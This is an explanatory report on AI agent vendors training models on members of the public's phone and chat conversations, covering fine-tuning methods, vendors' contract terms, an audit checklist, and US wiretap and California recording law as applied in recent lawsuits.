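# Using deployed agents' conversations with members of the public as training data

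## Who is in the conversation and how it becomes training data

Companies that build AI agents, meaning programs that hold a conversation and act on it, often keep those conversations and train later models on them. Businesses use the agents to answer phone calls and chats, so the people talking to them are mostly members of the public placing an order or asking about a bill. These people usually have no agreement with the company that built the agent. The practice raises legal questions about recording and personal data, and technical questions about how much of a conversation a model retains and what behavior it learns from it.

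In a lawsuit against ConverseNow Technologies, Eliza Taylor of Oakland, California, alleges that she phoned a Domino's to order a delivery and that an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and asked how it could help. She says she placed her order and gave her name, address and credit card details, believing that Domino's was the only other party on the line. She alleges that the voice came from ConverseNow, whose agent takes phone orders for more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarizes these allegations and lets the suit proceed without deciding whether they are true.

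Taylor is the bystander in this call. A bystander is a person who talks with an AI agent, or is recorded by one, without having agreed to the terms of the company that supplies it. Domino's is the deployer, the business that uses the agent. ConverseNow is the vendor, which builds and runs the agent and may train models on its calls. The word "bystander" comes from research on home cameras. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) applies it to people whom a device records "without a contractual relationship to the vendor".

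The deployer and the vendor have a contract, but Taylor, by her own account, had agreed only to buy a pizza. Under ConverseNow's *Privacy Policy*, last modified in May 2026, merely interacting with the voice ordering platform counts as accepting the policy and consenting to everything in it, including the use of the caller's information for "improving" the company's products. The instruction for callers who don't accept is to "exit the Website immediately", which doesn't fit a phone call. Whether this legally amounts to consent varies from place to place.

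### Other ways to become a bystander

The same arrangement exists in website text chat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an earlier suit, Yockey v. Salesforce, in which the plaintiff alleged that Salesforce trained its own AI models on the messages customers sent to companies through its chat software.

A meeting notetaker records everybody once one participant accepts the vendor's terms. Justin Brewer, who sued the transcription company Otter.ai in August 2025, says it secretly recorded a confidential conversation of his (Michigan Public, 2025). Otter's notetaker joins the call as a participant, but it can do so automatically and without anyone being aware of it, according to *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* (Jackson, 2025). According to a July 2026 complaint against Granola, a rival product, that tool takes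 the sound directly from one user's computer, so the other people in the meeting see no extra participant. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) summarizes the complaint.

The roles are reversed when the agent makes the call. A customer can ask Google to book an appointment or find out how long the wait for a table is, and Google's automated caller then rings the business. Here the customer is the deployer, and the bystander is whoever picks up. A restaurant manager who has signed ConverseNow's terms can therefore be a bystander when another vendor's agent calls. Google records these calls "for quality assurance". When it calls on its own behalf to check opening hours, it tells staff that it records the call "to help improve Google services", according to the script in Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*. Staff can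 ask Google to stop calling, but the request only affects future calls. "Improve" could mean that an employee listens to a sample of calls and fixes a script, or that the recordings go into a training set.

Some bystanders never address the agent. Liu and colleagues point out that smart speakers can pick up guests and family members who have not used the device. An agent taking a phone order can similarly pick up someone talking in the background.

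### How a conversation changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts these weights. Agent vendors can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some vendors now do this routinely. *Introducing Decagon Labs* (Lu, 2026) reports that more than 80% of model traffic at Decagon, which makes customer service agents, runs on models the company trained itself. A conversation can enter that training in three ways.

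Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good examples. The vendor takes a conversation that went well and cuts it at one of the agent's turns. Everything before the cut is the input, *x*, and the agent's reply at that turn is the target, *y*. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to that reply, training changes the weights to reduce −log π(*y*|*x*). This makes the reply more probable, along with similar replies to similar requests. The target can also be a decision instead of a sentence. *Engineering fast, performant AI agents through fine-tuning* (Lu, 2025) describes pairing past customer queries with the correct procedure for each, so that a model learns to choose the procedure. Good examples can also come from humans. ConverseNow's live staff sometimes step in to finish a complicated order, and Taylor alleges that this also helps the system learn to handle similar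 orders later.

Preference training needs only a judgment that one reply is better than another, and people hand out such judgments all the time. A caller who says "no, two small ones, not one large" has not written a model answer, but has shown that the last reply was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, built a training method on remarks like this. They had a model rewrite the faulty reply in the light of the user's follow-up, discarded rewrites that scored worse than the original, and kept the rest as pairs, with the rewrite *y*⁺ preferred to the original *y*⁻. Training on the pairs then reduces the following quantity:

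$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the model responds to the preference. The quantity shrinks as the model favors the rewrite over the original by a wider margin than the frozen copy does. In the full method, *x* also includes a "persona", a summary of what the user tends to like, which a model writes from the user's past conversations.

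User messages contain plenty of feedback. Jin and colleagues sorted the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% repeated an earlier request with some feedback added, while only 1.25% were praise. These proportions shouldn't be applied to phone lines, because people ordering dinner may well behave differently from people chatting with a general assistant.

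Reinforcement learning on an outcome requires a score, called the reward, rather than a good example or a complaint. The reward might be 1 if the customer's problem was solved and 0 if it wasn't. Zhou describes the method as letting the model try things and telling it which attempts were better or worse. The model produces several replies to one request, each reply gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A vendor can't go back and test new replies on the customer from an old conversation. But old conversations supply realistic requests to practice on and a record of which exchanges ended well, which the vendor can use to build an automatic scorer. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Intercom, a customer service company that renamed itself Fin in 2026, went beyond feeding transcripts into its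 model and built reinforcement learning around real resolution outcomes.

People in the field use these terms loosely. Lu counts the preference method above as a kind of reinforcement learning, and says that Decagon typically starts with supervised fine-tuning and adds reinforcement learning afterwards. A vendor that says it "trains on calls" may be using any or all of these methods, so it is worth asking which. When an agent reads an address back to check it, the address becomes part of the agent's reply, and supervised fine-tuning on that reply teaches the model to produce the address unless someone removes it first.

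### Storing, looking up and training

Training on a transcript changes the model, but storing it or looking it up during a later call does not. People often confuse these practices, and one restaurant vendor does all three under a single notice.

Under its *Supplementary Voice Data Privacy Notice*, kea stores the audio of a call for 30 days and then destroys it, unless it has legal reasons to keep it longer. When the same person phones again, kea compares the number with its stored call data and can retrieve past orders, favorite items and dietary restrictions. The software copies this record into the text that the model works from during the call, without changing the model's weights. If kea deletes the record, the next call goes ahead without it. The company may also use transcripts, and recordings that do not directly identify the caller, to improve its language processing. If the improvement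 involves training, the conversation changes the weights, and destroying the audio on day 30 does not undo that change. The changed model also answers other people's calls, at any restaurant that uses it.

The model's weights retain mostly general patterns, such as the many ways people ask for extra cheese, but they can also retain specific details of the training data. Memorization means retaining such details, and regurgitation means outputting them, whether or not anyone tried to extract them.

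### Why vendors want the conversations

Companies train on these conversations partly because it is convenient. The law firm ZwillGen observes in *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) that the easiest data to get is whatever already passes through the product. But there is a better argument for the practice than convenience.

The usual alternative is to pay people to write sample requests and rank sample replies. Jin and colleagues object that annotators work in unnatural scenarios, that their judgments stay fixed while users' needs change, and that the supply grows only with the labeling budget. Real callers mumble, change their minds halfway through and ask for items that are no longer on the menu. A vendor that writes its own practice calls can include only the difficulties it has already thought of, so it will tend to miss the rare cases, where an agent most needs practice.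 Real conversations also have outcomes, so no annotator has to guess whether the order was right.

Callers can also benefit from this. Lu fine-tunes small models because large general ones respond too slowly for a phone call, and small ones follow instructions poorly without the extra training. Intercom reports in *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight when the new model took over, which means 22% fewer people were left with an unsolved problem. The company attributes the model's success in part to billions of data points from earlier customer service interactions, and calls the arrangement a flywheel because each model produces the data for improving the next.

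It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the conversations. The figure is for one customer, picked by the vendor, and it compares two whole models that differ in much besides their data. Jin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They trained one version on replies rewritten without the user's feedback and another on replies rewritten with it, and the second was better at following instructions and at suiting the individual user. This evidence is still a little indirect, because they had replaced ChatGPT's replies with those of a smaller model, Llama, so the users had been complaining about different replies from the ones being corrected. They also found that careful filtering was essential because raw conversations are noisy. The advantage in variety depends on which dataset the conversations are compared with. On their measure of how widely requests differ, real conversations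 scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for one well-known annotated dataset, but only slightly above the 0.848 for another.

Real conversations probably do make better agents, though nobody outside the vendors can say by how much. I think the agent is partly comparable to a human order-taker, who also improves with every call without anyone asking the callers' permission. But an employee's experience stays with the employee. ConverseNow advertises that millions of live conversations a month improve its system for "new and existing partners alike", so a call to one restaurant chain helps build a product that the vendor sells to others.

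### What an account holder has and a caller lacks

Even account holders, the people and businesses that have accepted a vendor's terms, are not especially well protected. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers and found that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. Still, account holders have had the chance to read some terms, and they often have a settings page and a way to opt out.

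A caller has none of this, and procedures designed for account holders tend not to work for anyone else. My AI Front Desk, for example, sells an AI receptionist and may use call recordings and transcripts to improve its models. Under its *AI Training Data Policy*, anyone who wants their information left out can send a request, which should identify their account, the data concerned and their legal basis for asking. Someone who phones a dentist and reaches the AI receptionist has no account to identify, and may not know that My AI Front Desk exists. Fin automatically excludes some business customers from its training, but these exclusions depend on the business, regardless of what its own customers prefer.

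Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the makers of 20 video doorbells and security cameras. Some acknowledged bystanders, but did so in disclaimers that passed responsibility to the device's owner. The analogy is imperfect, since a caller at least knows that a conversation is taking place, while a passer-by may not notice the camera. But in both cases the risk falls on someone who didn't make the choice. The deployer gets a cheaper phone line and the vendor gets its data, while the caller, who took part in neither decision, risks exposure.

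### The questions to settle

Anyone who wants to train on such conversations properly, or to judge whether a vendor did, has to work through the following questions. The questions roughly follow the data from the live call to the finished model and the complaints that come after it.

1. Where does the conversation go, and who along the way can say no?
2. Does wiretap and recording law allow the vendor to capture it?
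3. If so, may the vendor train on it under data protection law, and under the special rules for health information and for voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker?
4. What must the bystander hear beforehand, and when does the vendor need the bystander's agreement?
5. Which conversations should go into the training set, and how well can the vendor strip out the identities?
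6. How much will the model memorize, and how would anyone find out?
7. What will the model learn to value, if its reward comes from customers' reactions and business results?
8. What can the vendor still do for a person who objects once the training is over?

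## Tracing where the conversation goes and who can say no

To trace a conversation, an auditor starts by listing every copy of it. A phone call to an agent usually produces a recording and a transcript. The software may also write a summary, and the vendor may queue some transcripts for human review and later add a cleaned-up version to a training set. For each copy, the auditor notes who holds it, which contract term allows this, how long the holder keeps it, and who can stop its use.

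Deleting one copy often leaves the others in place. A vendor that destroys recordings after 30 days may keep the transcripts for years. Contracts describe only what companies have agreed to do. To check what they actually do, it helps to place a test call under an invented name, order something odd, and ask each company to find every record of the call.

### Following a conversation through Fin

Fin, the customer service agent mentioned earlier, is a good example because its maker publishes fairly detailed terms. The contracts still use the company's old name, Intercom, so "Intercom" here means the company and "Fin" means the agent. Intercom's customers are businesses, and its contracts call the members of the public who talk to those businesses "People".

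Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) treats whatever these people write to Fin as the business's data. Section 3.2 lets Intercom use that data during the contract to "provide and improve our Services". Section 3.4 lets it anonymize the data, own the result and keep using it after the contract ends. Intercom's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the part of the contract that covers personal data, lets the business have the original data deleted within 30 days of asking. If the business never asks, Intercom deletes the originals 180 days after the contract ends and clears its backups 14 days later.

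A phone call passes through more companies than a chat. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* (2025) names Twilio as the supplier behind its phone service and lets the business decide whether to record calls. Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' legal and security teams, lists the outside companies whose models may process a conversation. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with ElevenLabs, which turns Fin's replies into speech. Intercom's contracts forbid these companies from training on the text or storing it persistently, but a business cannot remove personal details before Fin sends the text to them.

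Fin also has a separate model that summarizes the person's problem from the conversation so that the software can search for an answer. Intercom's terms treat such output the same way as the conversation itself.

| Copy | Who holds it | Terms that apply | How long | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call recording | Intercom, with Twilio handling the call | Additional Product Terms | Until the business deletes it, or 180 days after the contract ends | The business, by switching recording off |
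| Transcript or chat log | Intercom | Terms of Service, 3.2; Addendum, 10 | The same | The business, by deleting it |
| Summary | Intercom | Additional Product Terms | The same | The business, by deleting it |
| Text sent to an outside model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another supplier | Addendum, 7 | Only while the model produces its reply | The business, by not using Fin |
| Training set | Intercom | Terms of Service, 3.2 and 3.4 | No end date | The business, for new training data only |

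The last column lists the business in every row but never the person who wrote the messages. An auditor would still have to add a row for human review. Lu, at the competitor Decagon, lists human annotators among the things the company has built to train its models. It would be worth asking who employs them and whether they see callers' names.

### What Intercom trains on, and since when

In *AI model training and fine-tuning*, Doyle tells customers that Intercom trains its models on logs of conversations between Fin and the public, but not on conversations between the public and a business's human staff. A training example typically contains the conversation, details such as its date and the length of the answer, and any help articles Fin looked up. Before training, Intercom removes details that identify the person or the business. A later section covers how well such removal works.

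Intercom obtained permission for this in stages. In April 2025 it put the current section 3.2 into its standard online terms. In August it announced that it would train its own models. Larger customers often negotiate their own contracts, which contained the new section only if signed in September or later.

A small business that accepted the online terms in the spring had therefore agreed to the word "improve" some months before Intercom announced what that would involve. For existing subscribers, new terms normally take effect when the subscription renews, and continuing to use the service counts as accepting them. None of this is hidden, but a shop owner would have had to notice one word in a long contract and guess what it would later cover.

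### Five exclusions and one switch

Doyle lists five types of business whose conversations Intercom automatically leaves out:

- businesses that have signed a business associate agreement, which US health privacy law requires when a supplier handles patients' information;
- businesses whose workspace Intercom hosts in the EU or Australia;
- businesses to which Intercom has already granted an opt-out;
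- businesses with a negotiated contract signed before September 2025;
- businesses on a trial account.

Fin's page about its models lists only the first three, so an auditor who relied on it would get the wrong answer for some businesses.

These exclusions don't depend on where the person lives. If a woman in Munich asks a shop about a refund, her conversation can go into the training set if the shop's workspace is in the US, while a man in Chicago is excluded if he writes to a shop whose workspace is in the EU. Two shops with identical chat windows can treat the same question differently because one signed its contract a month earlier. Exclusions can presumably also lapse, for instance when a trial becomes a paid subscription.

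Any other business can ask to opt out through its workspace settings. Intercom may take up to 30 days to process the request, after which it won't use that business's conversations to create "any further training data". This wording doesn't cover existing training data, so Intercom can apparently keep using it, even for future models. Doyle doesn't offer to retrain models that have already learned from that data, and warns that a business that opts out may miss some improvements in Fin's performance.

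The woman in Munich has no setting for opting out. She can't see which contract the shop has, where Intercom hosts the shop's workspace or whether the shop has opted out. If she writes to Intercom, it will tell the shop about her request, provided it can work out which shop she means. The contract between the two companies gives the shop "sole discretion and responsibility" for answering her, although data protection law may give her rights that the contract can't remove. The shop can delete her conversation or opt out its whole workspace, but Intercom's instructions don't describe a way to keep just one person's conversations out of training.

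Intercom makes one commitment that could help her. Doyle promises that the company will keep treating its anonymized training data as subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even though the law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. Doyle also promises that Intercom will keep its obligations as a "processor", a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. This is cautious, because the protections stay in place if the cleaning missed something.

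But it is hard to reconcile with section 3.4. If the training data is still personal data that Intercom handles for the shop, the shop should be able to have it deleted when it leaves, but if the data is anonymous, Intercom owns it and can keep it indefinitely. The addendum overrides the rest of the contract where they conflict, which favors deletion. Intercom could reply that anonymized data isn't personal data and so falls outside the addendum. A business that cares about this should get Intercom's answer in writing before it signs.

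### How other companies' terms compare

The companies that supply the underlying models promise more to businesses than to individuals. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use a business's content to improve its services unless the business explicitly agrees. An older version, the *Business Terms*, contained the same promise without the exception. Anthropic's commercial terms also bar it from training models on business customers' content.

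These promises bind only the model supplier. A vendor that truthfully advertises "OpenAI does not train on your data" may still train on the calls itself. Intercom, for example, forbids its outside suppliers from training on Fin's conversations but trains its own models on them.

A vendor can also give up the protection. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says that the owner of an API account can turn on data sharing. The API is the interface that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Some accounts that share data get free daily use of up to a million tokens (fragments of words) on the larger models and up to ten million on the smaller ones. OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential data, and by sharing, the account owner confirms that it has the appropriate permissions. A company that runs phone agents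 could therefore lower its bill by sharing its callers' conversations, and neither the restaurant nor the caller would see the setting.

How long OpenAI keeps a conversation depends on which part of the API the vendor's software uses. By default, OpenAI retains nothing from its transcription service. It keeps safety logs of live voice conversations for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. If the software uses the feature that stores whole conversations, OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes them. An auditor therefore needs to know how the vendor built the agent as well as which company supplied the model.

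The terms for personal accounts also affect bystanders, because users paste other people's words into their chats. A shop owner might ask ChatGPT to answer a customer's angry email, for example. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that the company may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and that opting out applies only to new conversations.

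Anthropic moved toward the same arrangement in 2025. Previously it trained on consumer chats only if users switched this on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic would instead train on them unless users switched this off. Anthropic, which made the change on October 8, 2025, describes the setting more gently, as users choosing to allow training. If a user allows it, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days, though it won't use deleted conversations in future training. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic still trains on conversations from users who opt out if they send them as feedback or its systems flag them for safety review.

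The angry customer has no say in any of these settings. Anthropic at least has a "Non-User Privacy Policy", previously called its notice on model training.

Google also treats the two groups differently. It is one of six developers that, according to King and colleagues, appear to train on consumer chats by default, but its contract with Intercom bars it from training on Fin's conversations. HubSpot, which sells software to businesses, turns AI training on by default and puts the control in the business's account settings.

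The table compares these terms with those of two voice vendors from the previous section, the restaurant vendor kea and the receptionist service My AI Front Desk. A dash marks a point to raise with the company.

| Service | Trains by default? | Who can opt out | How long it keeps conversations | Where bystanders come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Yes, with five exclusions | The business, for new training data only | Until 180 days after the contract ends, plus 14 for backups; no end date for anonymized data | As "People", whose consent the business must obtain |
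| OpenAI API | No | Not needed, but the account owner can opt in | Depends on the feature; safety logs usually up to 30 days | As "End Users", whose consent the business must obtain |
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes | The user, for new conversations | – | – |
| Claude, business | No | Not needed | – | – |
| Claude, personal | Yes | The user, with exceptions | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | In a separate policy for non-users |
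| kea | It may | – | Audio for 30 days | In a notice about voice data |
| My AI Front Desk | It may | Anyone, but the request should identify an account | – | – |

### Promises of consent that nobody checks

Intercom makes the business responsible for obtaining any permission the law requires. Under section 3.5 of Intercom's terms, the business guarantees that it has "all necessary rights, consents and permissions" to share the data. Under section 3.6, the business covers Intercom's losses if someone sues over that data. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* also require the business to tell people they are talking to an AI system, and make the business solely responsible for obtaining consent to record calls on Intercom's phone service.

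OpenAI similarly requires its business customers to obtain any necessary consents from end users, vouch for everything they submit and cover claims that arise from it. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also require businesses that use ChatGPT to obtain these consents.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because the business knows who its customers are, where they live and what its industry's rules require. Sher makes this point about Fin, describing the business as "uniquely positioned" to judge whether its intended use is appropriate. A software company can't research the law for every business that buys its product.

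A business can hardly explain a use of data that it doesn't understand. A dentist who has read "provide and improve our Services" in the vendor's terms can't tell patients whether a model will learn from their messages. The vendor knows, and it also supplies the chat window or the voice that answers the phone, so it could easily include a standard notice for the dentist to adapt.

The problem gets worse when a vendor builds on another company's model. OpenAI relies on the vendor's promise that the callers have agreed, and the vendor relies on a similar promise from the restaurant. Each company can hold a signed assurance of the caller's consent even though nobody has asked the caller. Intercom's addendum lets a business audit Intercom once a year at the business's own expense, but has no provision for Intercom to check on the business. The business's promise to cover losses protects Intercom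 if a customer sues, but doesn't ensure that anyone tells the customer beforehand.

Before adding a restaurant's calls to a training set, a vendor could easily have an employee ring the restaurant and listen to the greeting. If the greeting doesn't mention what the law requires, the vendor can leave those calls out until it does.

### Suppliers behind the vendor

A phone agent may rely on separate suppliers for the phone connection, the transcription, the language model and the voice, each with its own terms. As of March 2025, the data use addendum for Twilio's Voice Intelligence product gives Twilio the right to use logged data to train its own models and related models that other companies provide.

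Twilio does not necessarily train on Fin's calls. It handles them as part of Intercom's phone service, which needn't involve Voice Intelligence, and Intercom's addendum prohibits suppliers from using personal data for other purposes. But a vendor that added Voice Intelligence without reading that product's addendum could give Twilio training rights after telling its own customers that nobody would have them. The auditor should therefore check which of a supplier's products the vendor uses, because the supplier's name alone doesn't show whether it has training rights.

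Intercom promises 20 days' notice before it adds or replaces a supplier, but a business must join an email list to receive it. The business can then object on reasonable data protection grounds and, if the two sides can't agree, end the contract. Callers receive no notice under this procedure.

### What "improve" can come to include

A clause that lets a vendor improve its services permits more uses as those services expand. When Fin announced the in-house training in 2025, it planned to start with models that find and rank help articles. Such a model outputs only a choice of articles, which leaves little room for it to repeat a customer's words. By March 2026 Intercom's Apex model was writing the answers, and a model that writes can reproduce text it has memorized. The permission in section 3.2 covers training both kinds of model.

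The range of people who benefit has grown too. In its 2025 announcement, Intercom promised to use the models only "to improve Fin performance for our customers". The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that by April 2026, outside developers could pay to use Apex and Fin's search models in their own products. Those developers are arguably customers as well, so Intercom hasn't clearly broken its promise. But a shop that agreed to help improve its own support agent is now also helping to improve a product for unrelated software companies.

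A narrower clause would name the kinds of model the vendor may train, who may use them, and what happens to the training data when the business stops using the vendor. It would also require a new agreement before the vendor went beyond those limits. The wording also matters in court, where judges have used vendors' terms as evidence of what the vendors are able to do with a call.

### Documents to ask for

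An auditor who has drawn the map can test it against the following documents:

1. **The contract that applies to this particular business**, with its date of signature, plan and hosting region. The version on the vendor's website may not be the one in force. Earlier versions matter too, if the agent was already taking calls under them.
2. **The data processing addendum and any business associate agreement**, together with written confirmation of whether the deletion periods cover the training set.
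3. **The list of suppliers and the vendor's contract with each**, including any separate addendum for transcription or call analysis.
4. **A record of the training and data-sharing settings**, with the date of each change and the name of whoever made it. This should include the vendor's own settings with its model supplier.
5. **The greeting or chat notice as the public hears or sees it**, with the dates of each version, and any evidence that the vendor checked it.
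6. **Storage and deletion logs for the test call**, covering the audio, transcript, summary and backups.
7. **The terms on which people review conversations**, including who employs the reviewers and whether they see names.
8. **An inventory of each training set**, showing which businesses and dates it covers, which models the vendor trained on it and who can use those models.
9. **The log of opt-outs and individual requests**, with a note of what the vendor did about training data it had already made.

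## Checking whether the conversation may be captured: wiretap and recording law

A vendor with all the right contracts can still break wiretap and recording laws as soon as its agent answers a call. Under these laws, whether a conversation may be captured depends on who listens or records and which of the speakers have agreed to it. Congress and the California legislature wrote the main American statutes in the late 1960s to address tapped phone lines, and neither statute mentions training. But in several recent cases, the vendor's interest in training on calls helped persuade a judge to treat it as a possible eavesdropper rather than as part of its client's equipment.

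### The federal Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act prohibits people and companies from intentionally intercepting phone calls and electronic messages, and lets victims sue. Intercepting a call means acquiring its contents while the call is under way. An agent that answers a live call therefore intercepts it, but a vendor that receives a recording the next morning does not.

The Act has a broad exception that applies when one party to the call consents. The restaurant is a party, and by installing the vendor's agent it has agreed to let the vendor hear the call, so federal law usually doesn't require the caller's permission.

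That exception doesn't protect someone who intercepts a call in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. Courts generally look for a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself, since otherwise every secret recording would lose the exception's protection. The people suing Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker, point to training as the wrongful purpose. They allege that Otter used conversations to improve its speech recognition and other models "for its own pecuniary gain", according to MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*. But wanting to profit from a better product is not a tort, so the argument seems to work only if the training would itself wrong the people in the meeting.

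Another exception covers providers of a communication service that intercept calls in the ordinary course of their business. The defense won on this exception in Lisota v. Heartland Dental. Megan Lisota is a patient whose dentist's office used Heartland to answer calls. Heartland used RingCentral's phone platform, which transcribed and summarized the calls and analyzed the callers' sentiment. Lisota alleges that nobody told her about the AI or asked for her consent.

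In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed Lisota's claim. According to Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in class actions, the court considered the automated analysis "critical to [RingCentral's] pitch" and considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. The court therefore rejected her argument that the tool served improper purposes of its own.

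Courts disagree about how far this exception extends. Some require the provider to show some connection between the interception and the service it sells, while others accept any legitimate business purpose. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) report in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that RingCentral qualified under both interpretations. The court distinguished cases in which a company had used intercepted messages to target advertising, which is a separate business from carrying the messages.

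The Lisota ruling was on a motion to dismiss, as were the Ambriz, Taylor and Otter rulings discussed below. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. None of these rulings therefore establishes what a vendor actually did with anyone's call, and a vendor that loses the motion can still contest the allegations as the case continues.

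Lisota was also free to amend her complaint, and she did so in February 2026. She now alleges that RingCentral sells the AI tools as a separate, optional product and trains its own models on patients' calls, according to National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026). She also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying offensively into someone's private affairs. The defendants' motion to dismiss the new complaint was due on March 6. Her new allegations target the weakest part of the first ruling, because it is harder to argue that the AI is essential to the phone service if a clinic can buy the service without it.

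Other vendors may struggle to use this exception. Both sides in Lisota agreed that the AI tool was a communication service, but ConverseNow, which takes pizza orders over the phone, might have to prove that it provides one.

### California's three recording rules

About a dozen states go further than federal law and require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records or intercepts it, a rule called all-party consent. In those states, the restaurant's agreement isn't enough. Many lawsuits over AI agents rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which lets a caller claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Three of its sections matter here, and a single call can violate more than one.

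Section 631 is the wiretapping rule. Judge Susan Illston sets it out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), her order in the Domino's case. It prohibits four things:

1. intentionally tapping a telephone line or instrument, or connecting to it without authorization;
2. willfully reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties;
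3. using or passing on information obtained in either of those ways;
4. helping, hiring or conspiring with someone else to do any of this.

The second item also covers messages sent from or received in California, so a vendor in another state should assume the rule applies when someone in California calls.

The third item is the only one that deals with what happens to a conversation after it is captured, and it depends on the first two. Section 631 doesn't restrict training on a call the vendor captured lawfully, but training on an unlawfully captured call can be a further violation. An auditor therefore needs to know which greeting callers heard on the day of each call, because improving the greeting later doesn't change whether the recordings already in the training set were captured lawfully.

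The fourth item exposes the deployer to lawsuits. In Jones v. Peloton, visitors to the exercise company's website sued Peloton over another company's chat software. Maatman, Donoho and Norimoto (2024) report in *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* that the judge let the suit continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the software company used the chats to improve its own AI. A restaurant could also be sued over its vendor's training, even if it doesn't benefit from the resulting model.

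Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a "confidential" conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The prohibition applies to the participants too, so a restaurant that secretly records its own calls can violate it.

ConverseNow argued that a pizza order can't be confidential because "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston called this flippant. Taylor had also given personal and credit card details, and earlier courts had accepted that sharing financial information over the phone can make a call confidential. An earlier suit against Home Depot had failed because the customer had only discussed products, exchanges and pending orders. Whether a call to the same phone line is confidential can therefore depend on what information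 the caller has to give.

A clear warning that the company records its calls greatly weakens a section 632 claim, because a caller who has heard it can hardly expect not to be recorded. The same warning may not defeat a section 631 claim. Farley and Saladrigas say that "this call may be recorded" may not be enough when an undisclosed company is analyzing the call live.

Section 632.7 covers the recording of calls between five pairs of devices involving cell phones or cordless phones, such as a cell phone and a landline, whether or not the calls are confidential. In Guerra v. Papa John's, the company's calls went to call centers run by Cognizant, where staff used computers connected by Ethernet cable. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in June 2026 that section 632.7 didn't apply because these computers were not landline, cordless or cellular telephones, as Loeb & Loeb explain in *Defeating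 the CIPA Call-Recording Wave*.

Unlike the rulings on complaints, this was a summary judgment, and Beeler found no genuine dispute in the evidence about the call centers' equipment. An AI agent runs on a server, so on her reasoning section 632.7 would rarely apply to one. California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) links to a report that the decision might shape later privacy cases. But Guerra doesn't help a vendor with the other two sections, because section 631 covers interception "in any other manner" and section 632 covers conversations by telephone "or other device". Even Loeb & Loeb, whose advice is for defendants, treats the argument from Guerra as a "secondary shield" and recommends a clear notice at the start of every call.

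### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

California courts exempt the parties to a conversation from section 631. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played it to other people. The appeals court found no violation, reasoning that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation".

In Ribas v. Clark (1985), the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A woman had asked someone to listen in on her call with her ex-husband, and the court allowed the ex-husband's claim against the listener. It saw a substantial difference between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, even if that auditor is a machine.

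An AI vendor resembles both the recorder in Rogers and the listener in Ribas. It is like the recorder because the restaurant chose the software and uses it for its own business. It is like the listener because the vendor operates the software, hears the call live and may have its own uses for what it hears. Federal judges in California have developed two main ways to decide which comparison fits.

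The extension test, which comes from Graham v. Noom (2021), treats a vendor as the deployer's tool unless the vendor actually uses the conversation for itself. The vendor in that case was FullStory, whose software let Noom replay the keystrokes, clicks and scrolling of visitors to its website. The plaintiffs didn't allege that FullStory used these recordings for itself, so the judge compared its software to the tape recorder in Rogers.

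Under the capability test, a vendor counts as an outside listener if it is able to use the conversation for its own ends. In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), which concerned similar software, the judge based the test on the structure of section 631. The third item in that section's list already covers using a conversation, so it would be redundant if the second item also required use. The judge also pointed out that the Ribas court never considered what the listener intended to do with the information.

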